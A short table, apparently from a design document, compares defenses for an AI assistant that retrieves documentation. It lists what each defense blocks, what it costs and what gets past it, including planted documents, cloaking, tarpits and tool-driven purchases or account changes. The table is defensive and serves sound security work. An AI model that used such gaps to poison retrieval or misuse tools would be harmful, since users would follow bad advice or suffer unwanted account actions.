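| CleanBase | Groups of three or more similar planted documents | False alarms, especially on similar pages | One or two documents per question, or dissimilar ones |
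| Separate official and community indexes | Forum posts that outrank the manual | Some useful forum answers go unused | Questions that only the forum covers |
| Limits on tools | Unwanted purchases, installations and account changes | More confirmations for users | Bad advice that a person follows |
| Pulling from the repository | Planted links, tarpits and cloaking | A build step to maintain | Harmful edits that a maintainer approves |
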